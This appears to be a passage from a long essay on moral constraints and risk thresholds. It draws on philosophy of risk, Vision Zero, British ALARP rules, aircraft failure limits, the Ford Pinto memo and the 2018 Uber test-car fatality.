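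The same problem can arise on the expedition. Suppose six members are in bad air, and one of them has a tank large enough to keep the other five alive. The leader cannot learn from physiology whether she may take the tank from its owner and let him suffocate. If she wants as many survivors as possible, she will take it, even though she accepts that everyone needs both air and water and makes sure that each of the five has both. The rule min(*a*, *w*) describes how well one person is supplied, but it doesn't specify how to combine the outcomes for six people.

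A moral constraint therefore needs its own justification, and the most promising candidate is that different people have separate claims. But separateness alone is not enough. Utilitarians accept that people are separate, and they point out that the five patients are separate people too, each with only one life. Justifying a constraint also requires the premise that a person's claim against being killed is stronger than another person's claim to be rescued, and that five claims to rescue do not combine to outweigh it. This premise is moral, so it is supported by cases such as Transplant and by arguments about status and prerogatives, not by facts about lungs.

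John Harris challenged the premise in 1975 by imagining a public lottery for organs. Suppose six people know that five of them will develop organ failure, but not which five. Without the lottery, each has one chance in six of surviving. If they agree that the healthy one will give up his organs, each has five chances in six. Before anyone falls ill, the rule benefits everyone, and nobody can complain of being sacrificed for someone else. Thomson's young man made no such agreement, and by the time the surgeon approaches him, he knows he is the one who would die. The lottery still suggests that separateness has most force when the victim is already identifiable, and less when everyone affected shares the same risk and has agreed to it.

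The comparison with the body fails in other ways too. A body deprived of air suffers whatever anyone believes, but a surgeon who kills the young man may come to no harm himself, and may save five patients who would have died if he had refrained. Measurement can establish a bodily threshold, such as a litre of water a day, but not where the moral threshold lies.

The air-and-water case shows only that not every requirement must have a price, so a moral constraint is not irrational merely because no benefit can compensate for violating it. It does not show whether a particular moral requirement has that structure. Someone who says that it does must name the people whose claims it protects and explain why benefits to others do not satisfy those claims. This is harder to explain when an act only risks a death, since almost every car journey carries some small chance of killing a stranger.

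## Road, workplace and aircraft rules that set a limit before weighing costs

Almost everyone thinks it is permissible to drive a friend to the airport, despite the small chance of killing someone on the way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* uses this example to show that an absolute rule against killing innocent people cannot sensibly forbid every act that might kill one. A rule that did would also forbid cooking with gas and prescribing penicillin. Similarly, regulators of roads, factories and aircraft cannot remove all risk, so to set a firm limit they have to decide how much risk to allow.

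### What an absolute rule implies about small chances

Huemer (2010), in *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk*, asks how an absolute rule should apply to an act that has a probability *p* of breaking it. On a zero-tolerance view, any *p* above 0 makes the act wrong. This is far too strict, because any act might break a promise that a person made years ago and has forgotten, so an absolute duty to keep promises would forbid every act. At the other extreme, the rule might apply only when *p* is 1, with costs and benefits deciding every uncertain case. Almost nothing is certain, so the rule would almost never apply. The surgeon could take the young man's organs as long as there was a faint chance that the man would survive.

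A cap is a middle position between these extremes. It sets a probability of harm, *t*, above which no benefit can justify the act. Critics ask why the cap should be 0.1% rather than 0.2%, and nobody has a good answer. Still, a legislature can pick a reasonable figure and keep to it, as it does with the voting age. A harder problem arises when people take many risks that are each below the cap.

Jackson and Smith (2006), in *Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty*, imagine two skiers on different slopes. Each will set off an avalanche that kills ten people unless a marksman shoots him first. The marksman's moral theory permits killing someone who means to kill, but absolutely forbids killing someone who endangers others unknowingly, and he cannot tell whether either skier knows of the danger. Suppose he may act only if the chance of killing someone unaware of the danger is at most 10%,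 and each skier independently has an 8% chance of being unaware. He may shoot either skier alone but not both, because the chance that at least one is unaware is 1 − 0.92², or 15.4%.

He could answer that the cap applies to each act separately, and that each shot is a separate act. But if he could kill both skiers with one bullet, the cap would forbid it because that single act would carry the whole 15.4%, and it is hard to believe that the number of bullets matters.

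If each of *n* independent acts has a probability *p* of killing someone, the chance of at least one death is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The table shows how this chance grows with *n* when *p* is one in 10,000 for every act, the most the cap allows.

| Number of acts | Chance of at least one death | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01% | 0.0001 |
| 100 | 1.0% | 0.01 |
| 1,000 | 9.5% | 0.1 |
| 10,000 | 63.2% | 1 |
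| 100,000 | 99.995% | 10 |

Ordinary driving has a low risk per trip but a high total number of deaths. In 2019 the United States had 36,096 road deaths, or 1.10 for every 100 million miles, according to Koopman's *How Safe Is Safe Enough for Autonomous Vehicles?* (2023). At that rate, a 20-mile trip to the airport carries about one chance in 4.5 million of a death. Any plausible cap on the risk of a single trip would allow an average trip of that length, so it would not reduce the total.

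Capping the total risk of punishing an innocent person across all convictions causes a different problem. Huemer imagines a court that convicts only when the chance of innocence is less than a thousandth of the cap, which is one in 10,000 if the cap is 10%. Even at one in 10,000, the chance of having punished at least one innocent person passes 10% after 1,054 convictions, and after a million the court will have punished about a hundred innocent people. A state that applied the cap to its whole record would have to demand better evidence with each conviction, until it could punish nobody. If jurors counted only their own past verdicts, the evidence needed to convict would depend on who sat on the jury.

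### Replies to the adding-up problem

Aboodi, Borer and Enoch proposed in 2008 that the cap should apply separately to each possible victim. Each skier then faces an 8% chance of being wrongly killed, which is under the 10% cap, so the marksman may shoot both. Criminal courts can also operate, because each citizen has only a small chance of being wrongly punished. Many of the limits set by safety regulators similarly apply to the yearly risk to one individual.

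Huemer answers with the example of a soldier who can end a just war in more than one way, saving many more lives than he takes. He can shoot the enemy leader's brother, who has a 10.1% chance of being an innocent civilian, which exceeds the cap. Or he can have a computer choose one of ten cities at random and destroy it, killing a million civilians. Each resident of the ten cities has a 10% chance of dying, which does not exceed the cap. The cap therefore forbids shooting the brother but permits destroying the city. A cap on each person's risk needs to be combined with a limit on total harm.

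Another reply restricts the absolute rule to intended killing. The driver on the way to the airport does not intend to hit anyone, so the rule does not apply and nobody has to calculate a probability. Huemer objects that the uncertainty returns when someone intends to kill a person who may or may not be innocent, as the marksman does. That objection hardly applies to road builders and factory owners, who do not target anybody. But the restriction also leaves regulators without a limit, because nobody intends the deaths they are trying to prevent.

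Ordinary numbers can also represent an absolute rule. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a scheme in which saving any number of lives earns at most 100 points, while killing an innocent person loses 1,000. No number of lives saved can then justify an act that is certain to kill an innocent person, but saving enough lives can justify a risk of up to 10%. If the 100-point ceiling covers both shots together, shooting both skiers loses 160 points in expectation and earns at most 100, which gives a reason to forbid the pair. The drawback is that once the total is close to the ceiling, saving another life adds almost nothing.

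Chad Lee-Stronach, in *Moral priorities under risk* (2020), argues that theories with lexical priorities can still give satisfactory guidance. Under a strict ranking, people would have to minimise the chance of a violation no matter what else they gave up, so he combines the ranking with a rule for ignoring sufficiently small probabilities. Huemer would instead give up absolute rules. If certainly breaking a rule counts against an act with finite weight *W*, then a probability *p* of breaking it counts *p* × *W*. Small risks then add up without paradox, but a large enough benefit will always outweigh *W*.

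Because risks add up across acts, a cap on single acts cannot be the only limit. A regulator, unlike the marksman, chooses a policy for a whole system, so she can limit both the total risk and each person's share. The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson suggests that exposing someone to a risk is acceptable only if the exposure is part of a fair system of risk-taking that works to that person's advantage. The airport trip is acceptable on this view if pedestrians also gain from living in a society with cars, and if the dangers don't fall mainly on people who get little in return.

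### Norcross on headaches and speed limits

Norcross (1997), in *Comparing Harms*, uses speed limits to argue that most people already seem to accept that enough small conveniences can outweigh some deaths. A national limit of 50 miles an hour in the United States would save many lives each year, and its main drawback would be inconvenience. Few people believe that the country is obliged to impose one. Norcross considers this position very similar to accepting that an innocent person may be killed to cure enough mild headaches, which most people think would be wrong.

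Morris (2011) reports an estimate by Friedman, Hedeker and Richter that repealing the federal limit of 55 miles an hour in 1995 led to 12,545 deaths over the following ten years. Norcross points out that the reasoning for lowering the limit to 50 to save lives also supports 40, 30 and eventually a ban on private cars.

He looks for a difference that would let people reject the killing but keep the speed limits. A governor who bombs a ruined city without knowing the survivors' names still wrongs the people he kills, so it is not enough that nobody knows which road victims would have lived under a lower limit. Consent does not supply the difference either, because children cannot vote and some of the dead are pedestrians, or people harmed by exhaust fumes who never went near a fast road.

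The distinction between killing and letting die looks more promising, but it blocks the comparison completely only if killing one person is worse than letting any number die. If killing were only, say, a hundred times worse, a hundred times as much convenience would justify it. Norcross tests this with a case in which a bomb will destroy all life on Earth unless a woman shoots a man who has wandered near its trigger. Hardly anyone thinks she should refuse to shoot, particularly as the man will die either way.

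The best reply considers a small risk spread across many people, as Norcross himself does in *Great harms from small benefits grow* (1998). He argues that one death is better than exposing five million people to a one-in-a-million risk of death each, since about five of them would die. People take risks of that size to get rid of a headache, for instance by driving to a pharmacy. If five million such risks are better than five million headaches, then one death is better than five million headaches.

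A critic can accept that each person may reasonably take the risk and still reject the conclusion by appealing to the separateness of persons, since someone killed to cure other people's headaches gets nothing in return. Contractualists, who judge rules by whether anyone could reasonably reject them, disagree about small risks spread over many people. Some judge a rule by each person's prospects in advance and would permit the faster roads. Others judge it by the results and doubt that anyone can justify it to the few who die. The first group also has to consider a lottery that kills one headache sufferer at random to cure the rest, which looks just as good in advance as the equivalent road risk. Their defence of fast roads also doesn't cover a pedestrian who bears the danger but never saves time.

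In *Principles of risk imposition and the priority of avoiding harm*, the legal scholar Gregory Keating argues that avoiding serious injury has priority over providing benefits, because injury damages people's ability to live lives of their own. He uses this to defend American safety laws that require more precaution than balancing costs and benefits would. His position lies between giving safety absolute priority and trading it against every other good, and in a later article (2019) he rejects the assumption that these are the only options.

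Norcross's argument is strong against the claim that no amount of convenience can outweigh a death, but it does not establish how much convenience should be enough. A regulator could also accept the argument and still set a maximum risk that any one person may bear, weighing costs only below that level.

### Sweden's Vision Zero and the speeds a body survives

In October 1997 the Swedish parliament passed a road safety bill by a large majority, with the aim of eventually eliminating traffic deaths and serious injuries. In *Vision Zero*, Tingvall and Haworth (1999) explain that the policy does not allow safety to be traded for mobility. Road planners traditionally started from the speed drivers wanted, then added as much safety as seemed worth the money. Under the policy, they determine a road's speed from the force a human body can survive.

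The highest safe speed depends on what a car might hit. Tingvall and Haworth proposed the following long-term maximum speeds, assuming that cars are as safe as the best designs and everyone wears a seat belt.

| Type of road | Maximum speed |
|---|---|
| Cars can hit pedestrians | 30 km/h |
| Cars can hit each other from the side, as at junctions | 50 km/h |
| Cars can collide head-on | 70 km/h |
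| Neither side nor head-on collisions are possible | 100 km/h or more |

A car's kinetic energy grows with the square of its speed, so a car has about 2.8 times as much at 50 km/h as at 30 km/h. The speed set for side impacts is lower than for head-on crashes because a car's sides have much less room to crumple than its front.

Planners can raise the permitted speed by changing the road. From 1998, Swedish engineers put steel-cable barriers down the middle of wide country roads and gave each direction an overtaking lane in turn. The barriers made head-on collisions very unlikely and cut deaths on these roads by roughly three quarters, while traffic kept moving at 90 km/h or more. Planners maximise mobility subject to the requirement that crashes be survivable, and the barrier lets faster roads meet that requirement. Within that limit, they can still trade money, land and travel time against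 each other.

Even a speed limit based on what the human body can withstand requires choosing an acceptable risk. Road Safety Foundation's *Determining Safe Speeds* (2025) acknowledges that nobody can identify a speed with zero risk, so most studies accept a 10% chance of death or serious injury in a crash at the chosen speed. Drivers often brake before they hit something, which reduces the impact speed. But the "zero" is a goal for the whole country, and no single limit in the table guarantees it.

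Swedish authorities also do not have to follow the table the way an engineer has to meet a constraint. Many country roads without a central barrier still have limits of 80 km/h, and some have 90. *Nystart för nollvisionen*, a later plan for renewing the policy, places the safety targets among several goals of national transport policy. The overall goal also calls for economically efficient transport. Parliament chose the aim and experts proposed the speeds, but national and local authorities decide how quickly to rebuild roads or lower limits, and when they postpone a lower limit for lack of money, they are, for the time being, trading safety off against cost.

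Deaths have fallen substantially, but more slowly than planned. In 1998 the government set a target of no more than 270 deaths in 2007, half the 1996 level. There were still 519 in 2003, according to preliminary figures in Trafikverket's *Regeringsuppdrag en samlad redovisning av trafiksäkerhetsarbetet*, although traffic had grown considerably. The total was 471 in 2007 and a little over 200 in 2024. Vehicles and emergency medicine also improved in these years, so not all of the decline can be credited to Vision Zero.

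Economists object that refusing to put a price on safety can lead to more deaths. If a government can spend the same sum on a road barrier that saves two people a year or a hospital programme that saves ten, a strict rule that road safety comes first will fund the barrier and save eight fewer people a year. Rune Elvik of Norway's Institute of Transport Economics argued in 1999 that eliminating road deaths could cost so much that deaths from other causes would rise, because people with less money have worse health. His result depends on how strongly income affects mortality, which is difficult to measure, but the hospital example does not depend on that estimate.

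Sweden does not spend without limit on every dangerous road, so the objection is not decisive against its policy. Its planners still choose which barriers to build first, and they can sensibly do so by comparing lives saved per krona. Vision Zero makes a larger difference to what happens after a fatal crash. A cost-benefit analyst can accept a dangerous junction once making it safer would cost too much, but under Vision Zero the junction stays on the list of things to fix.

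The approach has spread beyond Sweden. The European Commission notes that Dutch road policy follows Tingvall and Haworth's speeds. In the United States, the National Academies' *Applying the Safe System Approach to Transportation Planning, Design, and Operations* (2025) adopts the principle that death and serious injury are unacceptable and contrasts it with cost-benefit methods. Safer cars may allow higher speeds in some places, but *Proposed Speed Limits for the 2030 Motor Vehicle* treats human tolerance as the final limit, even for cars that slow down automatically on slippery roads.

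### Britain's three regions of risk

The Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974 requires British employers to protect people "so far as is reasonably practicable". The Court of Appeal had already interpreted these words in 1949, in a case about a miner named Edwards who died when part of an underground roadway collapsed. It held that an employer must compare the risk with the money, time and trouble needed to avert it, and may leave out a precaution only if these are grossly disproportionate to the risk. An employer who is prosecuted must prove that nothing more was reasonably practicable.

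The Health and Safety Executive, the national regulator, added limits on either side of this test, expressed as an individual's yearly chance of death. It first worked them out for nuclear power stations in the 1980s, and in 2001 it applied them to other industries in *Reducing Risks, Protecting People*.

| Region | Worker | Member of the public |
|---|---|---|
| Intolerable | above 1 in 1,000 | above 1 in 10,000 |
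| Tolerable if risk is as low as reasonably practicable | between the limits | between the limits |
| Broadly acceptable | below 1 in 1,000,000 | below 1 in 1,000,000 |

The regulator rules out an activity in the intolerable region whatever its benefits, unless the operator can make it safer or there are exceptional reasons to keep it. In the middle region, the operator must keep reducing the risk until the cost of the next step would be grossly disproportionate to the risk it removes. Engineers call this level of risk "as low as reasonably practicable", or ALARP. In the broadly acceptable region, the regulator does not usually press for further reductions, but the operator must still take cheap and obvious precautions.

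In the middle region, the operator weighs costs against benefits with a bias towards safety. If a precaution costs *C* and prevents harm valued at *B*, the operator must take it unless *C* is greater than *D* × *B*, where *D* is the disproportion factor. In an ordinary cost-benefit analysis, *D* is 1. At the public inquiry into the Sizewell B nuclear power station, a witness for the nuclear inspectorate suggested a factor of up to 3 for risks to workers and between 2 and 10 for risks to the public, with the higher figures for higher risks. Suppose a precaution costs £3 million and prevents £1 million of harm. The operator would not have to take it with a factor of 1 or 2, but would with a factor of 10. The Health and Safety Executive has never set a general formula for *D*, so what ALARP requires in practice depends largely on judgement.

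The upper limits affect decisions less often than their place in the table suggests. Work accidents killed 124 workers in Great Britain in the year to March 2025, about one in 270,000. The average worker's risk is therefore far below the intolerable level but still above the broadly acceptable region, and the gross-disproportion test determines most precautions.

A worker who spent 40 years in a job exactly at the upper limit would have a 1 − 0.999⁴⁰, or 3.9%, chance of dying in an accident. Among a million workers at the limit, about a thousand would die each year, even though no individual's risk exceeded it. The regulator partly addresses this with a separate criterion for disasters, though it does not limit the number of small accidents. Under this criterion, an accident that might kill 50 or more people at once is intolerable if its estimated frequency is above one in 5,000 a year.

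Officials based the figure of one in 1,000 on the risks that workers in the most dangerous trades already ran, rather than on physiology or moral theory. They judged this to be about the most that society accepted. They set the limit for the public ten times lower because a factory's neighbours have not taken a job there and may gain nothing from it. Parliament wrote the words "reasonably practicable" into the Act, judges added the test of gross disproportion, and a regulator set the numbers, which are guidelines rather than part of the Act.

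Other approaches set different limits. Koopman lists a German one that reduces risk only as far as reasonable cost allows, and a French one that requires a new system to be at least as safe as the one it replaces. Positive risk balance applies the French idea to automated vehicles by comparing them with human drivers.

### Why one failure must not bring down an aircraft

Regulators usually class a system failure on a large passenger aircraft as catastrophic if it would destroy the aircraft and kill many people. They require that such a failure be "extremely improbable" and that it not result from a single fault. Europe's rules have contained both requirements for over twenty years. The US Federal Aviation Administration had long expected designers to guard against single faults, and in August 2024 it wrote the ban into its main rule on aircraft systems, section 25.1309.

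Guidance defines "extremely improbable" as a probability of about one in a billion (10⁻⁹) per flight hour. European guidance explains where the number came from. Older airliners had about one serious accident per million flight hours from operational and airframe-related causes, and failures of aircraft systems caused about a tenth of them. Regulators decided that new designs should do no worse, which gave a total of 10⁻⁷ per hour for all system failures. They then assumed that an aircraft has about a hundred possible catastrophic failures and divided the total equally, giving 10⁻⁹ for each.

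This addresses the adding-up problem in practice by deriving the cap on each failure from a limit on the total. The guidance states that the figure of a hundred was arbitrary. An aircraft with 300 such failures, each at the cap, would have a total risk of 3 × 10⁻⁷ per flight hour, three times the target. If a fleet flies 50 million hours a year, even the intended total of 10⁻⁷ implies about five accidents a year.

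The ban on single faults is needed alongside the probability limit because engineers don't know the probabilities exactly. A billion hours is about 114,000 years, so no manufacturer can test one part long enough to confirm such a low probability. Engineers calculate it from models and records of similar parts, and a calculation can leave out a bad batch of metal or a mechanic's mistake.

Suppose an aircraft depends on a single valve with an estimated failure rate of 10⁻⁹ per hour. If the estimate is badly wrong and the valve fails on the first flight, the aircraft is lost. Now suppose the aircraft has two independent valves, either of which can do the job, and each fails at a rate of 10⁻⁵ per hour. The chance that both fail in the same hour is 10⁻¹⁰. Even if the engineers were completely wrong about one valve and it fails at once, the other has only a 1 in 100,000 chance of failing in that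 hour.

The numerical limit is also necessary. Two valves that each fail on one flight in a hundred would satisfy the ban on single faults, but both would fail on the same flight once in 10,000 flights. Duplication also helps only if the valves fail independently. Two valves with the same electrical supply can fail together when the supply does, so designers have to look for shared causes of failure as well as count parts.

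A backup can also fail without anyone noticing, leaving the aircraft dependent on one working part. The 2024 American rule therefore requires designers to eliminate significant hidden faults where practical, or else shorten the time they can stay hidden. If two faults together would be catastrophic and one could stay hidden for more than one flight, the designer must also show that adding another layer of protection is impractical and that the remaining protection meets numerical limits.

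Designers may still trade weight, cost and maintenance against one another, as long as the result meets both requirements. Less serious failures have looser limits, for example about 10⁻⁷ per hour for those classed as hazardous. Engine discs are a partial exception to the ban on single faults, because no practical casing could be certain to contain every fragment of a burst disc. A separate rule instead requires designers to minimise the danger. Regulators chose these limits with help from committees that included manufacturers, and the manufacturers carry out most of the analysis.

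The precautions required against a single fault depend on how the manufacturer classifies the failure. The Boeing 737 MAX had software that could push the nose down based on a single sensor. Boeing rated a false activation as less than catastrophic because it assumed pilots would recognise and correct the problem within seconds, so the precautions against single faults did not apply in full. On two flights, in October 2018 and March 2019, the software repeatedly pushed the nose down after false sensor readings. Both planes crashed, killing 346 people in total. Boeing then changed the software to compare two sensors and stay off when they disagree.

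## The Ford Pinto and Uber's test car

Airliner makers had to meet federal limits on system failures. Ford had no such limit on fuel leaks after rear-end crashes when it began selling the Pinto, a small, cheap car, in September 1970. Uber was also largely free to decide how its automated test cars responded to pedestrians in Arizona, where one of the cars killed Elaine Herzberg in March 2018. Both companies gave up some protection, Ford mainly to lower costs and Uber mainly to reduce false alarms. The records show several mistakes in each case, though critics often blame the tradeoff itself.

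### Ford's 1973 memo

In 1973 two Ford analysts, E. S. Grush and C. S. Saunby, estimated the cost and monetary benefit of preventing fuel leaks when vehicles roll over. They assumed the change would cost $11 per vehicle for 11 million cars and 1.5 million light trucks.

| Item | Number | Price each | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths prevented | 180 | $200,000 | $36.0 million |
| Serious burn injuries prevented | 180 | $67,000 | $12.1 million |
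| Burned vehicles prevented | 2,100 | $700 | $1.5 million |
| All benefits | | | $49.5 million |
| Cost of the modification | 12.5 million | $11 | $137.5 million |

The modification would have cost about 2.8 times as much as the harm it prevented, so by this calculation it was not worth making.

The memo became famous through Mother Jones' *Pinto Madness* (1977), which claimed that 500 to 900 people had burned to death in Pintos. Mother Jones (1977) also printed the arithmetic separately, under a heading that mentions the rollover test. Later versions left out the rollover test. The Spokesman-Review, a newspaper in Washington State, presented the figures as the cost of building the Pinto with and without a safer tank, and gave expected sales of 11 million. Ford built only about 3 million Pintos in ten years. The Center for Auto Safety, a campaign group, describes a study suggesting that paying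 for deaths and injuries would be cheaper than changing the tank. The philosopher Michael Sandel, in *Ford Pinto Case*, a lecture on pricing lives, also connects Ford's cost-benefit analysis with rear collisions.

Gary Schwartz, a UCLA law professor, disputed this account in "The Myth of the Ford Pinto Case" (1991). Overlawyered, a website critical of American injury lawsuits, summarises his findings. The memo covered American cars in general, not just Fords. It dealt with rollovers rather than rear-end collisions, and it did not consider what Ford might have to pay in court. Ford wrote it for the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety regulator, to support its objection to a proposed rule. The figure of $200,000 per death was the regulator's own and consisted mostly of lost future earnings. The Pinto had already been on sale for about three years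 when Ford wrote the memo, so the memo could not have guided the car's original design.

### How Ford designed the tank

Ford did weigh cost against the safety of the Pinto's tank, but the evidence comes from other documents. In 1972 a Pinto stalled on a California freeway and another car hit it from behind. The driver died and her 13-year-old passenger, Richard Grimshaw, suffered severe burns. The legal scholar Barbara Ann White quotes the appeal court in *Grimshaw v. Ford Motor Company*, which found that Ford knew from crash tests that the tank could cause serious injury or death in a collision at 20 to 30 mph. The court also found evidence that Ford could have fixed the defects cheaply but put off doing so after "balancing human lives and limbs against corporate profits".

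The evidence showed that Ford could have protected the tank at 34 to 38 mph by strengthening the rear and adding crush space, at a cost of $15.30 a car. An internal report from 1971 recommended delaying some tank protection until 1976 to save $20.9 million. The jury awarded $128 million, according to *The Case of the Exploding Pinto* (2017). Most of this was punitive damages, which the trial judge cut to $3.5 million.

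Ford's critics also said that it had insisted on a car weighing under 2,000 pounds and costing under $2,000. The law professor Richard Epstein reported this allegation in a 1980 article opposing Indiana's criminal prosecution of Ford over another Pinto fire. Ford was acquitted in that case. If the allegation is true, Ford treated price and weight as constraints and traded off protection of the tank against other features within those limits.

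Other small cars had similar weaknesses. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety's *Status Report* (1973) recorded fuel leaks from all six cars struck from behind in tests at 36 to 40 mph, including the Pinto. Schwartz found that Pintos made up 1.9% of cars on the road in 1975 and 1976 and had 1.9% of the fatal accidents involving fire. Their overall death rate was also typical for a small car. They did worse than comparable cars only in fatal fires after rear impacts.

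NHTSA nevertheless pressed Ford into recalling 1.5 million Pintos in 1978. It knew of 38 rear-end collisions that had caused leaks or fires, with 27 deaths, far fewer than the magazine had estimated. The encyclopedia entry *Ford Pinto* quotes researchers who asked why NHTSA singled out the Pinto when most small cars would have failed the same 35 mph test. An official compared Ford to a shoplifter who complains that his friends got away with it. NHTSA did not accept the Pinto's ordinary overall record as an excuse for this weakness, but its failure to pursue the other cars made the policy look arbitrary.

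### The value of a statistical life

Economists now usually price safety measures using the value of a statistical life, which is the rate at which people exchange money for small changes in their risk of death. Suppose 100,000 people would each pay $91 to remove a one-in-100,000 chance of dying. Together they would pay $9.1 million, and on average one fewer of them would die. Viscusi (2015), in *Pricing Lives for Corporate Risk Decisions*, gives $9.1 million as the figure for American transport policy at the time. Estimates come mainly from the extra pay workers receive for dangerous jobs.

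The rate applies only to small risks. Someone who would pay $91 to avoid a one-in-100,000 risk of death would not accept $9.1 million for certain death. *Pricelessness and Life* (2005) quotes the economist Harold Demsetz, who described a rational person's goals as "all substitutable at the margin". His claim is about small exchanges, so it can be true even though no amount of money can replace a person's whole life.

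Viscusi argues that companies should use the value of a statistical life more often and set it higher than they have in the past. He blames the courts' hostility to corporate risk analysis for General Motors' poor attention to safety before its 2014 recall of faulty ignition switches. If a jury is likely to punish a company for writing down the price of a life, its managers have a reason not to analyse the risk at all. They will still decide how much to spend on safety, but nobody will be able to check whether they set the value of a life too low. Viscusi therefore proposes legal protection for companies that analyse product risks.

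Ford's 1973 calculation is very sensitive to the price per death. With the other figures unchanged, the modification would have been worth making at about $689,000 per death. Adjusted for inflation, $9.1 million in 2015 equals about $1.7 million in 1973, which would raise the benefits to about $320 million, more than twice the cost. Half that price would still justify the modification, so the result allows for a lower price to reflect the lower incomes of 1973. Even at Ford's own prices, applying a British disproportion factor of 3 would have required the change.

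This is partly hindsight, however. In 1976, Richard Thaler and Sherwin Rosen published one of the first estimates of the value of a life based on wages. They studied workers in unusually risky jobs and arrived at about $200,000 in 1967 prices. Ford would have reached the same decision with that estimate.

The method relies on what people would pay to avoid a risk, but Pinto buyers did not know about the risk and their passengers had no say in the purchase. A higher price does not answer this objection. Ford never gave buyers the choice of accepting a more dangerous tank to save $15.30, though some might have taken it.

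### What went wrong at Ford

Ford had to make some tradeoff between cost and fire risk. According to the evidence in *Grimshaw*, placing the tank over the rear axle would have protected it at 50 mph or more, but no design protects a tank at every speed.

It is hard to show that Ford used a bad exchange rate for the Pinto. Ford built about 2.4 million Pintos for the model years 1971 to 1976, so a $15.30 improvement would have cost about $36 million, or $1.3 million for each of the 27 deaths that NHTSA counted. That is far above the regulator's figure of $200,000 but somewhat below the modern figure, which is $1.7 million in 1973 money. The case for the improvement is stronger if we include burn injuries and any deaths that the regulator missed or that occurred later. However, the calculation also assumes that the improvement would have prevented every death, which overstates its benefit.

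In a discussion of automated vehicles with colleagues, Koopman calls the Pinto a "poster child" for cases where a safer design costs more than the lawsuits a company expects to settle. The 1973 memo does not support this, because it includes no legal costs. Kuipers makes a better point in the same discussion, that engineers and managers learn to maximise utility without learning to define it carefully, and tend to leave out trust because it is hard to price. The memo also left out the damage to Ford's reputation, which lasted for decades.

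A minimum requirement for rear impacts would have made the decision less dependent on such estimates. NHTSA eventually imposed one, which required cars from the 1977 model year to keep fuel leakage below a set limit in a 30 mph rear impact. Manufacturers could not use their own calculations to justify a weaker tank. Regulators still had to choose the speed and the amount of leakage, and they were unsure how much good the rule would do. Later federal estimates ranged from no lives saved to 400 a year.

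### The last six seconds in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, Elaine Herzberg was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crosswalk. A Volvo SUV that Uber had fitted with its own experimental driving system was approaching at about 44 mph. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a federal agency that investigates accidents, reconstructed the crash from the car's records, and its report *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) gives the following sequence.

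| Seconds before impact | Software's classification | Predicted path | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary | None |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary | None |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane | None |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and unknown object | Alternates between stationary and along the next lane | None |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary | None |
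| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane | None |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane | Plans to steer around it |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane | Detects an emergency and suppresses braking for one second |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane | Sounds an alarm and begins a plan to slow gradually |
| 0.02 | – | – | Operator turns the wheel |

The car hit Herzberg at 39 mph, and she died at the scene. It had slowed slightly before the emergency only because it was preparing to turn right at the next junction.

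The sensors detected her in time, but the software never classified her as a pedestrian. Whenever it changed its classification, it discarded her previous positions, so it could no longer detect that she was moving. When it kept the same label long enough to track her, it predicted that she would travel beside the car rather than cross in front of it, because it assumed that a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane would continue along that lane. Even for an object correctly classified as a pedestrian, the software did not assign crossing the road as a goal unless a crosswalk was nearby.

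Uber knew that people cross outside crosswalks. Its operators routinely encountered pedestrians doing so, and their training included motorised dummies that stepped into the road. Uber's cars had driven this route about 50,000 times before the crash.

### False alarms and missed detections

Uber suppressed braking for a second because its software sometimes detected emergencies that did not exist. Unnecessary hard braking is dangerous, particularly when another car is close behind. In 25 of the 37 earlier crashes and incidents involving Uber's cars in automated mode, another vehicle hit the test car from behind. The NTSB does not report how many of these followed unnecessary braking, and human drivers also get hit from behind.

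Suppose *p* is the probability that a detected hazard is real, *H* is the harm from hitting it, and *h* is the harm from braking hard needlessly. If braking would prevent the collision, it reduces expected harm when *pH* is greater than (1 − *p*)*h*, or equivalently when *p* is above *h*/(*H* + *h*). If hitting a person is 1,000 times as bad as a needless hard stop, the car should brake at any probability above about 0.1%. Engineers can set this threshold directly or through penalty weights in the planning software.

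This seems to favour braking, although close to this threshold about 999 of every 1,000 hard stops would be unnecessary. If those stops often injured passengers or following drivers, *h* would be larger than the engineers assumed and the threshold should be higher. With a higher threshold, the car would make fewer needless stops but miss more real hazards. Engineers cannot reduce both errors by moving the threshold of a given detector, so they need better sensors, better software or more time.

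Uber's one-second delay gave the software more time to check the hazard, but a car at 43 mph travels about 19 metres in that time. The delay also gave the operator a chance to take over, but the software did not sound an alarm until 0.2 seconds before impact.

Even after the delay, the software braked hard only if it could avoid the collision within fixed limits. It could not slow the car at more than 7 metres per second squared (0.71 g), although the car could manage about 0.92 g on that road. It also could not increase the deceleration by more than 5 metres per second squared each second, so it needed 1.4 seconds to reach full permitted braking. If these limits made a collision unavoidable, the software sounded the alarm and slowed the car gradually, rather than braking hard to make the impact less severe.

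By a rough calculation, if the car had started braking 1.2 seconds before the original impact, without any delay, it would still have hit Herzberg at about 35 mph because its braking had to build up so slowly. Uber later allowed deceleration to build up four times as fast. With that change and the same maximum of 0.71 g, the car would have hit her at about 23 mph, and she would have had a much better chance of surviving. The original rule did not count a slower collision as a benefit.

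### The operator and the missing safeguards

Uber relied on the operator to take control in an emergency. She was streaming a television show on her phone and looked down for about five of the last six seconds. The NTSB found that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to react and could probably have avoided the crash or reduced its severity. It named her failure to monitor the road as the probable cause. The contributing factors it listed included Uber's poor risk assessment and supervision, Herzberg's crossing away from a crosswalk while impaired by drugs, and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing. Prosecutors declined to charge Uber in 2019. The operator pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation.

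Her inattention was serious, but Uber should have expected some operators to stop paying attention. People are poor at watching automation that rarely fails, and they watch less closely as it becomes more reliable. Between April 2017 and February 2018, Uber caught 18 operators breaking its phone rules. It had cameras facing the operators but seldom checked the recordings, and the NTSB found no evidence that anyone had reviewed hers.

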